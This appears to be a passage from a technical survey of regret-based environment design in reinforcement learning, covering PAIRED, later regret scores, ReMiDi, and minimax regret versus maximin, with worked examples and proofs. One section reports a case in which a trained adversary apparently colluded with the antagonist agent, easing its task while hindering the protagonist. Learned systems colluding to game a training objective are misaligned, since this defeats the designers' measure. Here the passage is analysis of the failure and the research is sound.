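In the mazes, an agent that reaches the goal after $M$ steps receives $1 - 0.9\,M/T$, where $T$ is the time limit. An agent that never reaches it receives 0. Suppose $T$ is 250, each agent runs four episodes, and the generator proposes a maze whose shortest route takes 25 steps. The antagonist reaches the goal twice, after 50 and 100 steps, for returns of 0.82 and 0.64. The protagonist reaches it once, after 200 steps, for a return of 0.28 and an average of 0.07. (These figures leave out discounting.)

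In the next round, the generator walls off the goal completely, and all eight episodes end with a return of 0.

| | Solvable maze | Unsolvable maze |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonist's best return | 0.82 | 0 |
| Protagonist's average return | 0.07 | 0 |
| Reward for PAIRED's generator | 0.75 | 0 |
| Reward for a return-minimizing adversary | −0.07 | 0 |

PAIRED's generator learns to build more mazes like the solvable one, whereas an adversary that minimizes return would learn to build more like the unsolvable one. Both agents can also learn from a successful episode in the solvable maze, but they learn nothing from the unsolvable one.

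The estimate of 0.75 is too low. The shortest route would earn 0.91, so the true regret is about 0.84, assuming the protagonist's four episodes are typical. If the protagonist later reaches the goal in 50 steps every time and the antagonist has not improved, the estimate drops to 0, although a route twice as fast exists.

The two agents face nearly the same learning problem. Neither can affect the other's return, so each can improve its regret-based reward only by raising its own return, and the other agent's return only adds noise to that reward. Dennis and colleagues found that agents learned to solve more complex mazes when they trained on the ordinary task reward and only the generator trained on regret. However, the policies in their maze transfer tests trained on regret.

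### How regret can produce a curriculum

Suppose the protagonist always fails in two mazes. The antagonist solves the short one in 25 steps and the long one in 150, for returns of 0.91 and 0.46. The generator's reward is therefore about twice as high for the short maze. Once the protagonist solves the short maze as quickly as the antagonist, the generator gets no reward for it, and the long maze becomes the better choice.

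Dennis and colleagues conclude that the generator gets the highest reward for the easiest task that the protagonist still fails. They compare such tasks to the "zone of proximal development", a term from educational psychology for what a learner can almost do. As the protagonist improves, the generator has to move on to harder tasks.

This argument is about incentives, and no theorem guarantees that training will behave this way. It depends on the bonus for speed, because without one the two mazes would give the generator the same reward. It also equates "easy" with "quick for the antagonist", so a short but confusing maze gives the generator a higher reward than a long, straight corridor.

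The incentive can also lead the generator to switch to the long maze too early. If the protagonist solves the short maze at full speed in half of its episodes and fails in the other half, its average return there is 0.455, and so is the estimated regret. The estimated regret for the long maze is slightly higher, at 0.46, so the generator already gets more reward by switching.

Regret-based generation also depends on how the environment is parameterized. Dennis and colleagues tried another design in which the generator went through the 169 squares in order and chose whether to place the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing in each. The agents ended up solving mazes with shortest routes of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 under the original design. They suggest that a randomly initialized generator of this kind builds more impossible mazes. Both agents then fail, every regret estimate is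 zero, and the generator has nothing to learn from. The designer therefore still has to choose parameters that give solvable environments reasonably often at random, which is similar to choosing good ranges for domain randomization.

### What holds at an equilibrium

PAIRED's main theorem assumes that the protagonist, antagonist and generator are in a Nash equilibrium. It also assumes that the generator and antagonist jointly best-respond to the protagonist, meaning that no other combination of environment and antagonist would give a larger difference in returns. Under these assumptions, the protagonist plays a minimax regret policy.

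To prove this, Dennis and colleagues treat the generator and the antagonist as a single player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist. This combined player's best antagonist is the optimal policy for whatever environment it picks. Its highest achievable payoff is therefore the protagonist's true maximum regret, which the protagonist's equilibrium strategy minimizes.

A small example shows why the joint assumption matters. A goal worth 1 is behind the left or the right door. Each agent can't see which and gets only one try. Suppose the generator puts the goal on the left and both agents always go left. Both earn 1, so the estimated regret is 0. If the generator alone moves the goal to the right, both agents fail and the estimate is still 0. If either agent alone switches to the right door, it loses its reward. No player gains by changing only its own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

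But the protagonist's regret is 1 when the goal is on the right. Choosing a door by coin toss would have limited its regret to 1/2 in both environments. The generator and the antagonist could expose this weakness if the generator moved the goal and the antagonist switched doors at the same time, but neither gains by changing alone.

The joint assumption can also fail in ways that better training would not fix. At the minimax regret equilibrium of this game, the combined player randomizes between putting the goal and antagonist both on the left and putting them both on the right. The antagonist therefore has to know where the goal is. In the maze experiments, it has the same limited view as the protagonist, and an antagonist with such a view can't match its choice to a hidden goal in a single try. A hidden mass or friction coefficient causes the same problem unless the agent can work out the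 value early in the episode.

Without the joint assumption, Dennis and colleagues prove the weaker result that at any Nash equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so the estimated regret in the generator's chosen environment can't be positive. If it were positive in some other environment, the generator would switch to that one.

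The two agents in the door example satisfy this condition, and so would two hoppers that fall over immediately in every environment. The result is informative about the protagonist's quality only if the antagonist is good. If the antagonist were optimal in every environment, the protagonist would have to be as well, but in the door example an agent that can't see the goal can't have such a policy.

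Dennis and colleagues therefore tried to strengthen the antagonist in two variants of PAIRED. One used a population of agents and subtracted their average return from the return of the best one. The other trained two agents and used whichever was currently doing better as the antagonist. Both performed worse than the original PAIRED with its fixed antagonist, probably because the generator can't learn to cooperate with an antagonist whose identity keeps changing.

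### When the generator and the antagonist collude

The method can also fail when the generator cooperates with the antagonist. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of systems that behaved unexpectedly, describes an early attempt to use PAIRED for robot control in which training failed. The generator could change the resistance of a joint during the episode. It appeared to tell the two agents apart, making the task much harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist.

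Nobody established how the adversary recognized the agents. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the two agents had begun to visit different states, so the adversary could tell from the current state which one was acting. The antagonist may also have learned to return to states that the adversary could recognize.

If the forces depend only on the current state, the difference in returns is still formally a valid regret, because a protagonist that copied the antagonist's movements would face the same gentle forces. But it would then be learning which movements make the adversary stop applying force, which is useless on a real robot. If the adversary can tell the agents apart by other means, the difference is not even formally a regret, because the two returns come from different environments.

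A maze builder can't collude in this way, because it finishes the maze before either agent moves. The fixed schedule of torques in the published hopper experiments also prevents this collusion, but it makes the adversary weaker than RARL's, because a schedule can't respond to the robot's posture.

### What the regret signal costs

A return-minimizing adversary needs only the protagonist's return, which training already measures. Regret also requires the best achievable return in each proposed environment, which means solving the environment. To estimate this return, PAIRED trains an antagonist, which requires another network and, if both agents run equally many episodes, twice as many episodes per environment as the same method without an antagonist. *PACE* (2026) describes training an explicit antagonist as inefficient.

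The extra computation produces only an estimate of regret, which is often too low. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that early in training, the antagonist fails in hard but solvable environments as well as impossible ones, so the estimated regret is 0 in both. PAIRED therefore avoids solvable mazes that neither agent has solved yet, along with unsolvable ones, whereas a return-minimizing adversary seeks out both.

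FARR, a method from 2022, instead trains a separate policy for each environment it evaluates. This takes a lot of computation, so with a fixed budget, getting better estimates means evaluating fewer environments. The policy may also fail to master a hard environment that an agent can learn only by practising on easier ones first.

The estimate can also be too high. If an environment gives a return of 1 or 0 by coin toss, whatever the agent does, every policy has an expected return of 1/2 and the true regret is 0. But the best of the antagonist's four episodes will average 15/16, so PAIRED's estimate will average about 0.44. A generator that could add such randomness would be rewarded for doing so. This error does not arise in a deterministic maze, because the antagonist's best return can't exceed the optimal expected return.

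### Estimating regret without an antagonist

Most later methods drop the antagonist and compute a score from the protagonist's own episodes. They often use this score to decide which randomly generated environments to replay. *TRACED* (2025) describes two common scores, both of which use the value network that many reinforcement learning algorithms already train to predict future return.

- **Maximum Monte Carlo** compares the highest return so far in an environment with the value network's predictions.
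- **Positive value loss** averages how far outcomes exceeded the predictions, counting every shortfall as zero.

The first score fails in the same way as a weak antagonist, because it misses what the agent has never achieved. The second is harder to connect to regret. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) observe that it favours environments where the agent does better than expected, whereas in a challenging environment the agent would more often do worse than expected.

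The alternative score, maximised negative advantage, estimates how much return the agent missed. Suppose the value network predicts a return of 0.2 at the start of a maze. The agent reaches a square next to the goal, where the prediction is 0.9, and then moves away. If the predictions are exact, moves have certain outcomes and discounting is ignored, some policy can earn at least 0.9 from the start by retracing the agent's steps to that square and continuing from there. The regret is therefore at least 0.7. The score averages such estimates over the episode.

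This lower bound fails when the value network is too optimistic. For example, if a wall separates the agent from the goal but the network still predicts a value of 0.9, the unsolvable maze gets a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any maze that the agent has never solved. This correction restores PAIRED's protection against impossible mazes, but the score, like PAIRED's, can't identify a solvable maze until an agent has solved it.

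They also use this score to train a generator that builds each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it. Training takes about four times as long as with methods that replay stored mazes, so dropping the antagonist is not enough to make a learned generator quick to train.

Some tasks allow a more reliable estimate of regret. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems* studies agents whose only task is to stay safe in a deterministic simulator. One safe episode proves that a setting is solvable, so the best achievable return in that setting is known from then on. The method, feasibility-guided exploration, concentrates on settings that have been proven solvable but where the current policy is likely to fail. It also trains a classifier to predict which settings are solvable, and keeps sampling some that the classifier labels unsolvable, so that the policy gets more chances at settings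 it has never survived.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. A single model writes a training environment as a computer program, together with a hint that must not contain the answer. The same model then tries to solve the environment with and without the hint, and the difference in average return is the estimated regret. In one generated game, the hint raised the average return from 0.30 to 0.65, giving an estimated regret of 0.35.

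If the model does well both with and without the hint, it has mastered the environment. If it fails both times, Liu and colleagues classify the environment as intractable, although the hint may have been too weak. The estimate can be negative, because hints sometimes misled the smaller models. Under idealized assumptions, the model is optimal without hints in every valid environment at any equilibrium where neither role randomizes.

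Hints require fairly few extra attempts. In the games experiments, the model learns from 64 attempts at each environment without the hint and makes another 16 with it. Liu and colleagues combine regret with a second term in the designer's reward. Regret, with negative estimates set to zero, has a weight of 0.4. The second term has a weight of 0.6 and is highest when the model succeeds in 40% to 60% of its attempts without the hint.

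## When worst-case return and worst-case regret select different policies

Estimating regret is worth the extra computation only if minimax regret and maximin return lead to different policies. Dennis and colleagues give a small example in which they do.

| Policy | Return in $\theta_1$ | Return in $\theta_2$ | Worst return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

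No policy can earn more than 0 in $\theta_2$. Maximin selects A, because A's worst return is 0 and B's is −1, so it gives up 100 in $\theta_1$ to avoid losing 1 in $\theta_2$. Minimax regret selects B. If random mixtures of the two policies are allowed, maximin still always selects A, and minimax regret selects B with probability 100/101.

The uniform average also selects B here, but it selects the wrong policy in the second example, which has six policies and five environments. A return of 75 or more counts as success, and a return of 0 as failure.

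| Policy | Returns | Average | Worst return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 in every environment | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| B to F | 0 in one environment (a different one for each policy), 100 in the other four | 80 | 0 | 100 |

Averaging returns selects one of the policies that sometimes fail, while maximin and minimax regret both select A. Under any distribution over the five environments, the expected returns of B to F average 80, so at least one of them beats A. Domain randomization would therefore still select a policy that fails somewhere, whatever frequencies it used.

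This example depends on choosing only one of the six policies. A policy that picks one of B to F at random before each episode has an expected return of 80 in every environment. It ranks above A on both worst-case return and worst-case regret, although it fails one time in five.

### A condition under which minimax regret guarantees success

Dennis and colleagues prove a theorem about tasks with a clear line between success and failure. It has three conditions:

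- Every return is either a success, between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, or a failure, between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$, and every success is better than every failure.
- The gap between the two classes is larger than the spread within either of them. If $C = S_{\min} - F_{\max}$, then $S_{\max} - S_{\min} < C$ and $F_{\max} - F_{\min} < C$.
- Some policy $\pi^*$ succeeds in every environment where success is possible.

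Every minimax regret policy then also succeeds in every environment where success is possible.

The proof compares $\pi^*$ with a policy that fails in some solvable environment. In a solvable environment, $\pi^*$ earns at least $S_{\min}$ and no policy earns more than $S_{\max}$, so the regret of $\pi^*$ is less than $C$. In an unsolvable environment every policy fails, so the regret of $\pi^*$ is at most $F_{\max} - F_{\min}$, which is also less than $C$. A policy that fails in a solvable environment earns at most $F_{\max}$ where $\pi^*$ earns at least $S_{\min}$, so its regret there is at least $C$. It therefore can't minimize the highest regret, because the regret of $\pi^*$ is less than $C$ in every environment.

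Maximin has no such guarantee. In the first example, B succeeds in the only environment where success is possible, but maximin rejects it because its worst failure has a lower return than the other policy's worst failure.

The condition on the spread is easy to violate. Under PAIRED's maze reward of $1 - 0.9\,M/T$, successful runs earn between 0.1 and almost 1, a spread of nearly 0.9. A failure earns 0, only 0.1 less than the lowest successful return. Suppose the best achievable returns in two mazes are 0.95 and 0.15. One policy reaches both goals but is slow in the first maze, earning 0.2 and 0.15. A second policy earns 0.95 in the first maze and fails in the second. Their highest regrets are 0.75 and 0.15, respectively, so minimax regret selects the second policy, even though it fails in a solvable maze.

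A smaller bonus for speed would fix this. With a reward of $1 - 0.4\,M/T$, successes range from 0.6 to 1, so the spread of 0.4 among them is smaller than the gap of 0.6 between failure and the slowest success. But removing the bonus entirely would remove the incentive for PAIRED's generator to propose easy mazes before hard ones.

Under partial observability, often no single policy can succeed in every environment where success is possible, as in the earlier example of a goal hidden behind one of two doors.

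### How far apart the two objectives can be

Let $V_\theta$ be the best achievable return in environment $\theta$, and let $m$ be the maximin value, the highest worst-case return of any policy. Maximizing worst-case return and minimizing worst-case regret lead to the same policies when $V_\theta$ is the same in every environment, as in the second example, where it is 100.

When $V_\theta$ varies, a policy's highest regret still limits how bad its worst return can be. Suppose a policy $\pi$ has a highest regret of $r$, and let $\pi_m$ be a maximin policy. In every environment,

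$$U_\theta(\pi) \;\ge\; V_\theta - r \;\ge\; U_\theta(\pi_m) - r \;\ge\; m - r$$

The first step follows from the definition of $r$. The second holds because no policy's return exceeds $V_\theta$, and the third because $\pi_m$ has a return of at least $m$ in every environment. The worst-case return of $\pi$ is therefore at most $r$ below the best possible worst-case return.

There is also a limit on the regret of a maximin policy:

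$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi_m) \;=\; V_\theta - U_\theta(\pi_m) \;\le\; \max_{\theta'} V_{\theta'} - m$$

The first example reaches both limits. B's highest regret is 1, and its worst return is -1, which is 1 below the maximin value of 0. A's highest regret is 100, which is the highest achievable return minus the maximin value.

Training for minimax regret reduces $r$, which also tightens the limit on how much worst-case return the policy gives up. Training for maximin return does not lower the highest achievable return, so a maximin policy can be as wasteful as A. If some policy is nearly optimal in every environment, choosing by regret gives up almost no worst-case return, but choosing by worst-case return can still lose a lot of return in other environments.

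These limits apply to true regret, so a low regret estimate from a weak antagonist guarantees nothing about the worst return. The first limit is also of little use when $r$ is large, which happens when no policy does well in every environment.

### A case for maximin

Suppose a walking robot will work either on dry ground or on ice, and three policies are available.

| Policy | Dry ground | Ice | Worst return | Highest regret |
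|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Bold | 95 | −10 | −10 | 30 |
| Dry-ground specialist | 100 | −50 | −50 | 70 |

If the designer must choose one policy outright, maximin selects the cautious one and minimax regret selects the bold one. The cautious policy's return is 40 below the specialist's on dry ground, while the bold policy's is 30 below on ice.

If a return of −10 means a slow walk, the bold policy looks reasonable. It also has the higher average return unless the robot meets ice in more than about 54% of episodes. If −10 means a damaged robot, the designer should first check whether −10 is the right value. If the bold policy's return on ice should be below −20, its regret there exceeds 40 and minimax regret also selects the cautious policy. In that case, the apparent conflict between the rules came from a reward function that penalized damage too little.

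Sometimes no penalty expresses what the designer needs. A safety requirement may set a minimum return, such as 0, that the robot must reach on every surface, however much return it gives up on dry ground. The maximin value shows whether any policy can meet this requirement. Here it is 20, so at least one can. A regret of 30 does not show this, because regret measures only the gap from the best return achievable on the same surface. The designer could also minimize regret among only the policies that meet the requirement, but in this example only the cautious policy does.

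Mixing the policies doesn't settle the question either. Using the cautious policy in 5 of every 13 episodes and the bold one in the rest lowers the highest regret to about 18 and raises the expected return on ice to about 1.5. But the robot still uses the bold policy in most episodes on ice, with any damage that causes.

An expected return can also hide rare accidents. The bold policy would average −10 on ice if it earned 20 in nine episodes out of ten and −280 in the tenth. Maximin and minimax regret both use expected returns within each environment, so this policy is equivalent under either criterion to one that always earns −10 there. A designer who worries about rare accidents has to change the reward or look at the distribution of returns.

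### Regret depends on options that nobody chooses

The example below, with two environments, illustrates the objection that minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

| Option | Returns | Highest regret with two options | Highest regret with three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (8, 2) | 4 | 8 |
| Second | (3, 6) | 5 | 5 |
| Third | (0, 10) | not available | 8 |

With only the first two options, minimax regret selects the first. Adding the third raises the best achievable return in the second environment from 6 to 10, and minimax regret switches to the second option, not the third. Maximin selects the second option in both cases because its worst return is 3 regardless of the other options.

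The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. He felt that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) had already compared decision rules by the axioms they satisfy, including this kind of independence.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* proves that any option that is best in at least one scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a suitable extra option. A person who controls the list of options could therefore steer the decision. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player who minimizes regret is indifferent between three actions but strictly prefers one of the remaining two when the third is removed, so no single ranking of the actions can describe both choices.

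One reply, from *Econometrics For Decision Making*, is that Chernoff supported his objection with little more than the feeling that a reasonable rule would not behave this way. Another is that an added option can change how the existing options rank only if it is strictly better than all of them in some environment, because otherwise the best achievable return in every environment stays the same. Axioms for minimax regret usually include this weaker form of independence, as in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026). Adding a dominated option as a decoy therefore can't change the choice, as *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes.

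Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats the dependence on unchosen options as a sign of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without known probabilities. If the probabilities are known, a policy's expected regret is the expected best achievable return minus the policy's own expected return. The expected best achievable return is the same for every policy, so minimizing expected regret is equivalent to maximizing expected return, and unchosen options no longer affect which policy is chosen.

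Maximin has a corresponding weakness, because its choice depends on rewards that no policy can influence. If every policy in the first example from Dennis and colleagues receives a bonus of 200 in $\theta_2$, A earns (0, 200) and B earns (100, 199), so maximin switches from A to B. The regrets stay the same because the bonus cancels out. Differences that affect every policy's return are common in simulators. For example, a longer route to the goal lowers the return of every policy.

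*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) shows that choosing between maximin and minimax regret means choosing between axioms. Both rules satisfy a set of shared conditions, such as preferring an option that is better in every environment. Maximin is the only rule that satisfies these and also keeps its ranking of the existing options when others are added, and when the same fixed payoff is mixed into every option in every environment. Minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies the shared conditions and keeps its ranking when the mixed-in payoff differs between environments, and when the added options are never uniquely best.

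For trained policies, the objection matters mainly when the set of available policies changes. If PAIRED's antagonist learns the third option in the table, the estimated regret of the first option rises from 4 to 8, and the protagonist's target changes. This change looks like a flaw if the list of options is arbitrary, but like a correction if the robot could always have earned 10 in the second environment and the antagonist just hadn't learned how.

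### When regret cannot be reduced

A more practical problem appears when some environments have high regret that no policy can lower. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues illustrate this with T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left or right end of the crossbar, and the agent can't see which. It earns 1 for choosing correctly and −1 otherwise. Tossing a coin gives an expected return of 0 and a regret of 1 in both mazes, and no policy has a lower maximum regret.

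The generator can also build ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. Regret in these can't exceed 0.9, so a generator that maximizes regret keeps proposing T-mazes even after the agent has nothing left to learn from them. At equilibrium, it samples each T-maze half the time and never an ordinary maze. An agent that tosses a coin in T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze is already a minimax regret policy, because its highest regret is 1.

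The minimax regret objective ranks all policies with the same worst-case regret equally, and training stops improving the agent in environments that the generator no longer proposes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

Their refinement, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, solves a series of games:

1. Find an equilibrium of the ordinary minimax regret game.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the environments proposed so far.
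3. Let a new adversary choose among the remaining environments, and train only the behaviour that is still free.
4. Repeat until the adversaries have covered every environment.

In the maze example, the first round fixes the agent's policy in the T-mazes as a coin toss. The second round trains the agent in ordinary mazes, which look different from T-mazes from the start. Its regret in the T-mazes stays at 1, but its regret in the ordinary mazes can fall to zero if a single policy can solve them all.

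The refined policy always remains a minimax regret policy. In each new game the agent could keep its old policy, so its highest regret over the remaining environments can't increase, and its behaviour in the earlier ones doesn't change. But the refined policy may not reach the lowest possible regret in the remaining environments. For example, if an ordinary maze looks exactly like a T-maze at first, the agent has to choose at random there too.

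Minimizing maximum regret afresh after every observation can undo the original guarantee, though it would be simpler. In an example from Beukman and colleagues, an agent must bet 100 on which of two environments it is in, after seeing a signal that is right 99% of the time. If it always follows the signal, its expected return is 98 and its regret is 2. If it instead minimizes maximum regret after seeing the signal, ignoring how likely each environment now is, it tosses a coin, and its regret measured from the start is 100. The refinement avoids this by changing behaviour only in situations that the earlier games never reached.

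#### Experiments with the refinement

ReMiDi, the algorithm for this refinement, approximates the series of games with several collections of environments. Beukman and colleagues compared it with a method that stores randomly generated environments with high regret and trains only on those. They gave both methods the exact regret so that estimation errors could not cause any failure. A third method stored the environments with the lowest return.

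In one test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. Sometimes it could see which was correct, and sometimes it had to guess. The reward for a right or wrong pull was 1 or −1 when the answer was visible, and 10 or −10 when it was hidden. Guessing has an expected return of about −9.7 and a regret of about 19.7, while regret with a visible answer can't exceed 2. A policy that guesses when the answer is hidden and pulls a wrong lever when it is visible therefore still minimizes worst-case regret. The standard regret method trained almost entirely on hidden answers and did poorly when the answer was visible. ReMiDi guessed equally well and also solved every task with a visible answer.

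In the maze test, the standard method trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did worse than ReMiDi on held-out ordinary mazes. In another version, the generator could blindfold the agent, and the standard method trained mostly on mazes where it did. The agent still learned to solve many of the test mazes, so training on environments with irreducible regret can still be useful.

The robot test combined walking under disturbances with a task in which the robot had to guess an arbitrary hidden action. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over ten runs for walking without disturbances.

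| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest regret | −50 ± 2 | −19 ± 14 | 67 ± 19 | 126 ± 68 |
| Lowest return | −49 ± 4 | −16 ± 3 | 86 ± 15 | 148 ± 67 |
| ReMiDi | 257 ± 35 | 321 ± 16 | 193 ± 2 | 344 ± 21 |

The differences are large, and selecting environments by return did not avoid the problem. Both baselines spent most of their training on the guessing task.

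Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain irreducible regret. They acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, either because one policy can do well in every environment or because imperfect regret estimates happen to hide it. They expect it to matter more as estimates improve and environments become more varied. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a sequence of observations could occur in an earlier set of environments. Beukman and colleagues could do this exactly in their experiments, but it might not be possible in a complicated simulator.

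#### Related refinements and later scores

The idea of refining minimax regret is older than environment generation. In *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, Nordbrock (1974) listed eight properties that a rule for statistical decisions should have. None of the common rules has all eight, but an iterated version of minimax regret does under certain conditions. Beukman and colleagues suggest going further in a similar direction by breaking ties on the second-worst environment, then the third-worst, and so on.

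Some later generators use a more direct measure of whether the agent can learn. SPADE, for example, favours environments that the model solves in about half of its attempts. This score can't distinguish a T-maze from a half-learned task, because an agent that guesses which way to turn succeeds half the time however long it trains. To tell them apart, the generator would have to measure whether success improves with training.

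### What defenders of maximin can reply

The first example counts against maximin only because the uncertainty set includes $\theta_2$, where no policy can succeed. Without $\theta_2$, maximin selects B. A designer can avoid this kind of failure, and the extra pessimism of a rectangular set, by choosing the set carefully.

Puppe and Schlag's analysis gives some support for removing hopeless environments, although doing so may look like changing the problem to suit the rule. They consider a firm whose possible profits in a recession are all lower than its possible profits in a boom. In this case, the usual axioms for maximin also allow a rule that ignores the recession and ranks options by their worst result in the boom. The axioms single out maximin only if the best payoff in each state is higher than the worst payoff in every other state. An unsolvable maze breaks this condition because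 its best return is 0, which is no higher than the worst return in any other maze.

Puppe and Schlag find that the axioms for minimax regret need the same overlap, so the axioms don't favour regret over maximin here. In practice, minimax regret automatically gives unsolvable mazes little weight, while a designer using maximin has to remove them.

Limits on the adversary can also keep a task solvable. In Dennis and colleagues' hopper experiment, the adversary could at first apply only a tenth of the robot's strength, and this limit rose to the robot's full strength over 300 rounds of training. After that, the return-minimizing adversary was strong enough to make the task impossible, and the hopper's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary had the same strength but kept the task solvable. The result shows that maximin training needs a suitable limit, but not that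 regret is better when maximin training has one.

Checking each environment before training on it is more direct. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, combine such checks with a zero-sum game in which a large language model writes both the environments and the policies as computer programs. Each round has four steps:

1. The language model writes several variants of a policy for the newest environment, and the system keeps the best one.
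2. The system measures the success rate of every stored policy in every stored environment.
3. It computes the mixture of policies with the highest worst-case success rate over the stored environments.
4. The language model writes several variants of the newest environment, and the system keeps the one in which this mixture does worst.

The payoff is a success rate between 0 and 1, so the adversary would do best by generating an impossible environment. To prevent this, the maze generator must confirm that a path to the goal exists, taking locked doors and keys into account. In a navigation task with obstacles, the check enlarges each obstacle by the agent's radius before searching for a path. In the driving task, the instructions require the language model to leave at least one feasible way to drive, which is a weaker safeguard than finding one by search.

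These checks remove impossible environments. If a success rate of 1 is possible in every environment that remains, the best achievable payoff is the same everywhere, so maximin and minimax regret select the same policies. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest adding minimax regret in future work, but in the maze task it would change little as long as the agent has enough time to follow the path.

The final mixtures were tested on environments not used in training. On three standard maze tasks, the mixture and the latest policy alone both succeeded every time. In an unseen town in the driving simulator, the mixture scored 0.71, the latest policy 0.62 and a uniform mixture of all the policies 0.13. These are averages over only two runs, and the standard mazes were much easier than the ones generated during training. The experiments also included no regret-based generator, so they show that a maximin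 system can work with solvability checks, but not that it works better than one based on regret.

Such checks take little compute when solving the task means finding a path on a map. It is much harder to verify whether a hopper can stay upright under a given schedule of torques. The obvious way to find out is to train a policy that does it, which already takes most of the compute needed to estimate regret.

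## Computing minimax-regret policies when the candidate models are known

PAIRED needs an antagonist because it never solves the environments it proposes. When there are only a few small, known models, value iteration can solve each one and give its best achievable return. Finding the single policy with the lowest maximum regret across the models is much harder than solving each model separately.

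Planning researchers call such a list an uncertain MDP, and they used regret as an objective for it about a decade before PAIRED. Xu and Mannor's *Parametric Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2009) proposed regret as a less cautious alternative to maximin return. Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first appeared in 2009) applied it to uncertain rewards. In 2013 and 2017, Ahmed and colleagues extended it to lists of sampled models whose transition probabilities can also differ.

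### Uncertain rewards

Regan and Boutilier wanted to spare users from stating an exact reward for every state and action. Users instead answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain reward is at least 5, and each answer narrows the set of possible reward functions. Their planner looks for the policy with the lowest maximum regret over the remaining reward functions and uses the result to choose the next question.

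When the transition probabilities are known, a vector $f$ can represent a policy by listing how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return under a reward vector $r$ is then $r \cdot f$. If $g$ is the vector of a rival policy, the planner's problem is

$$\min_{f} \; \max_{r,\,g} \; \big(r \cdot g - r \cdot f\big)$$

The algorithm solves it in a loop:

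1. Find the policy with the lowest maximum regret against a short list of pairs, each made up of a reward function and a rival policy.
2. Search all possible rewards and rivals for the pair against which this policy has the highest regret.
3. If this regret is higher than the maximum from step 1, add the pair to the list and repeat. Otherwise, the policy is optimal.

Step 2 uses exact search to do what PAIRED's generator and antagonist are trained to do together. It is also the slow step, because it requires solving a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, the program has a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. The loop usually ends after a few rounds, but each round can take a long time.

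The formula requires the transition probabilities to be known. If they are uncertain too, the same policy visits states at different rates in different models, so a single vector $f$ cannot represent the policy.

### Why regret does not split up state by state

Robust value iteration computes maximin policies one state at a time. Regan and Boutilier doubted that this would work for regret, because it would let the adversary set the rewards separately at each stage. A two-state example shows the difficulty.

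An agent starts in state A, where it can leave at a cost of 0 or 6, or move to state B at no cost. In B it can take a shortcut, which costs 0 or 10, or the main road, which always costs 4. Leaving, the shortcut and the main road all end the episode. The two unknown costs are independent, so there are four possible models. With costs instead of rewards, regret is a plan's cost minus the lowest achievable cost in the same model.

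| Cost of leaving | Cost of shortcut | Lowest achievable cost | Regret of leaving | Regret of shortcut | Regret of main road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The main road has the lowest maximum regret, 4, compared with 6 for leaving and 10 for the shortcut. But when leaving costs 6, its regret is either 6 or 2, depending on the cost of a shortcut in B, a state the agent never visits. Regret compares an action in A with the best plan for the whole model, so it depends on costs in B. Maximin uses only the worst cost of leaving, which is 6 whatever happens in B.

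### A Bellman equation for regret

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, found a way to divide a policy's regret among the states it visits. Let $c(s,a)$ be the expected cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $v^*(s)$ be the lowest achievable expected cost from $s$ onwards, both in one fixed model. The gap of an action is what the agent loses by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards:

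$$\text{gap}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v^*(s') - v^*(s)$$

The regret of a policy is then the expected sum of the gaps along its path:

$$\text{Regret}(s,\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\text{gap}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\text{Regret}(s',\pi)\Big]$$

The equation holds because the $v^*$ terms of successive steps cancel. Only the policy's total cost and the value of the starting state remain, and their difference is the regret.

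The main-road policy moves on to B and then takes the main road. In the model where leaving is free and the shortcut costs 10, moving on to B has a gap of 4, because the agent could have left at no cost and now incurs a cost of at least 4. Taking the main road has a gap of 0, because it is the lowest-cost choice left. In the model where leaving costs 6 and the shortcut is free, moving on has a gap of 0 and taking the main road has a gap of 4. The gaps add up to the correct regret of 4 in both models.

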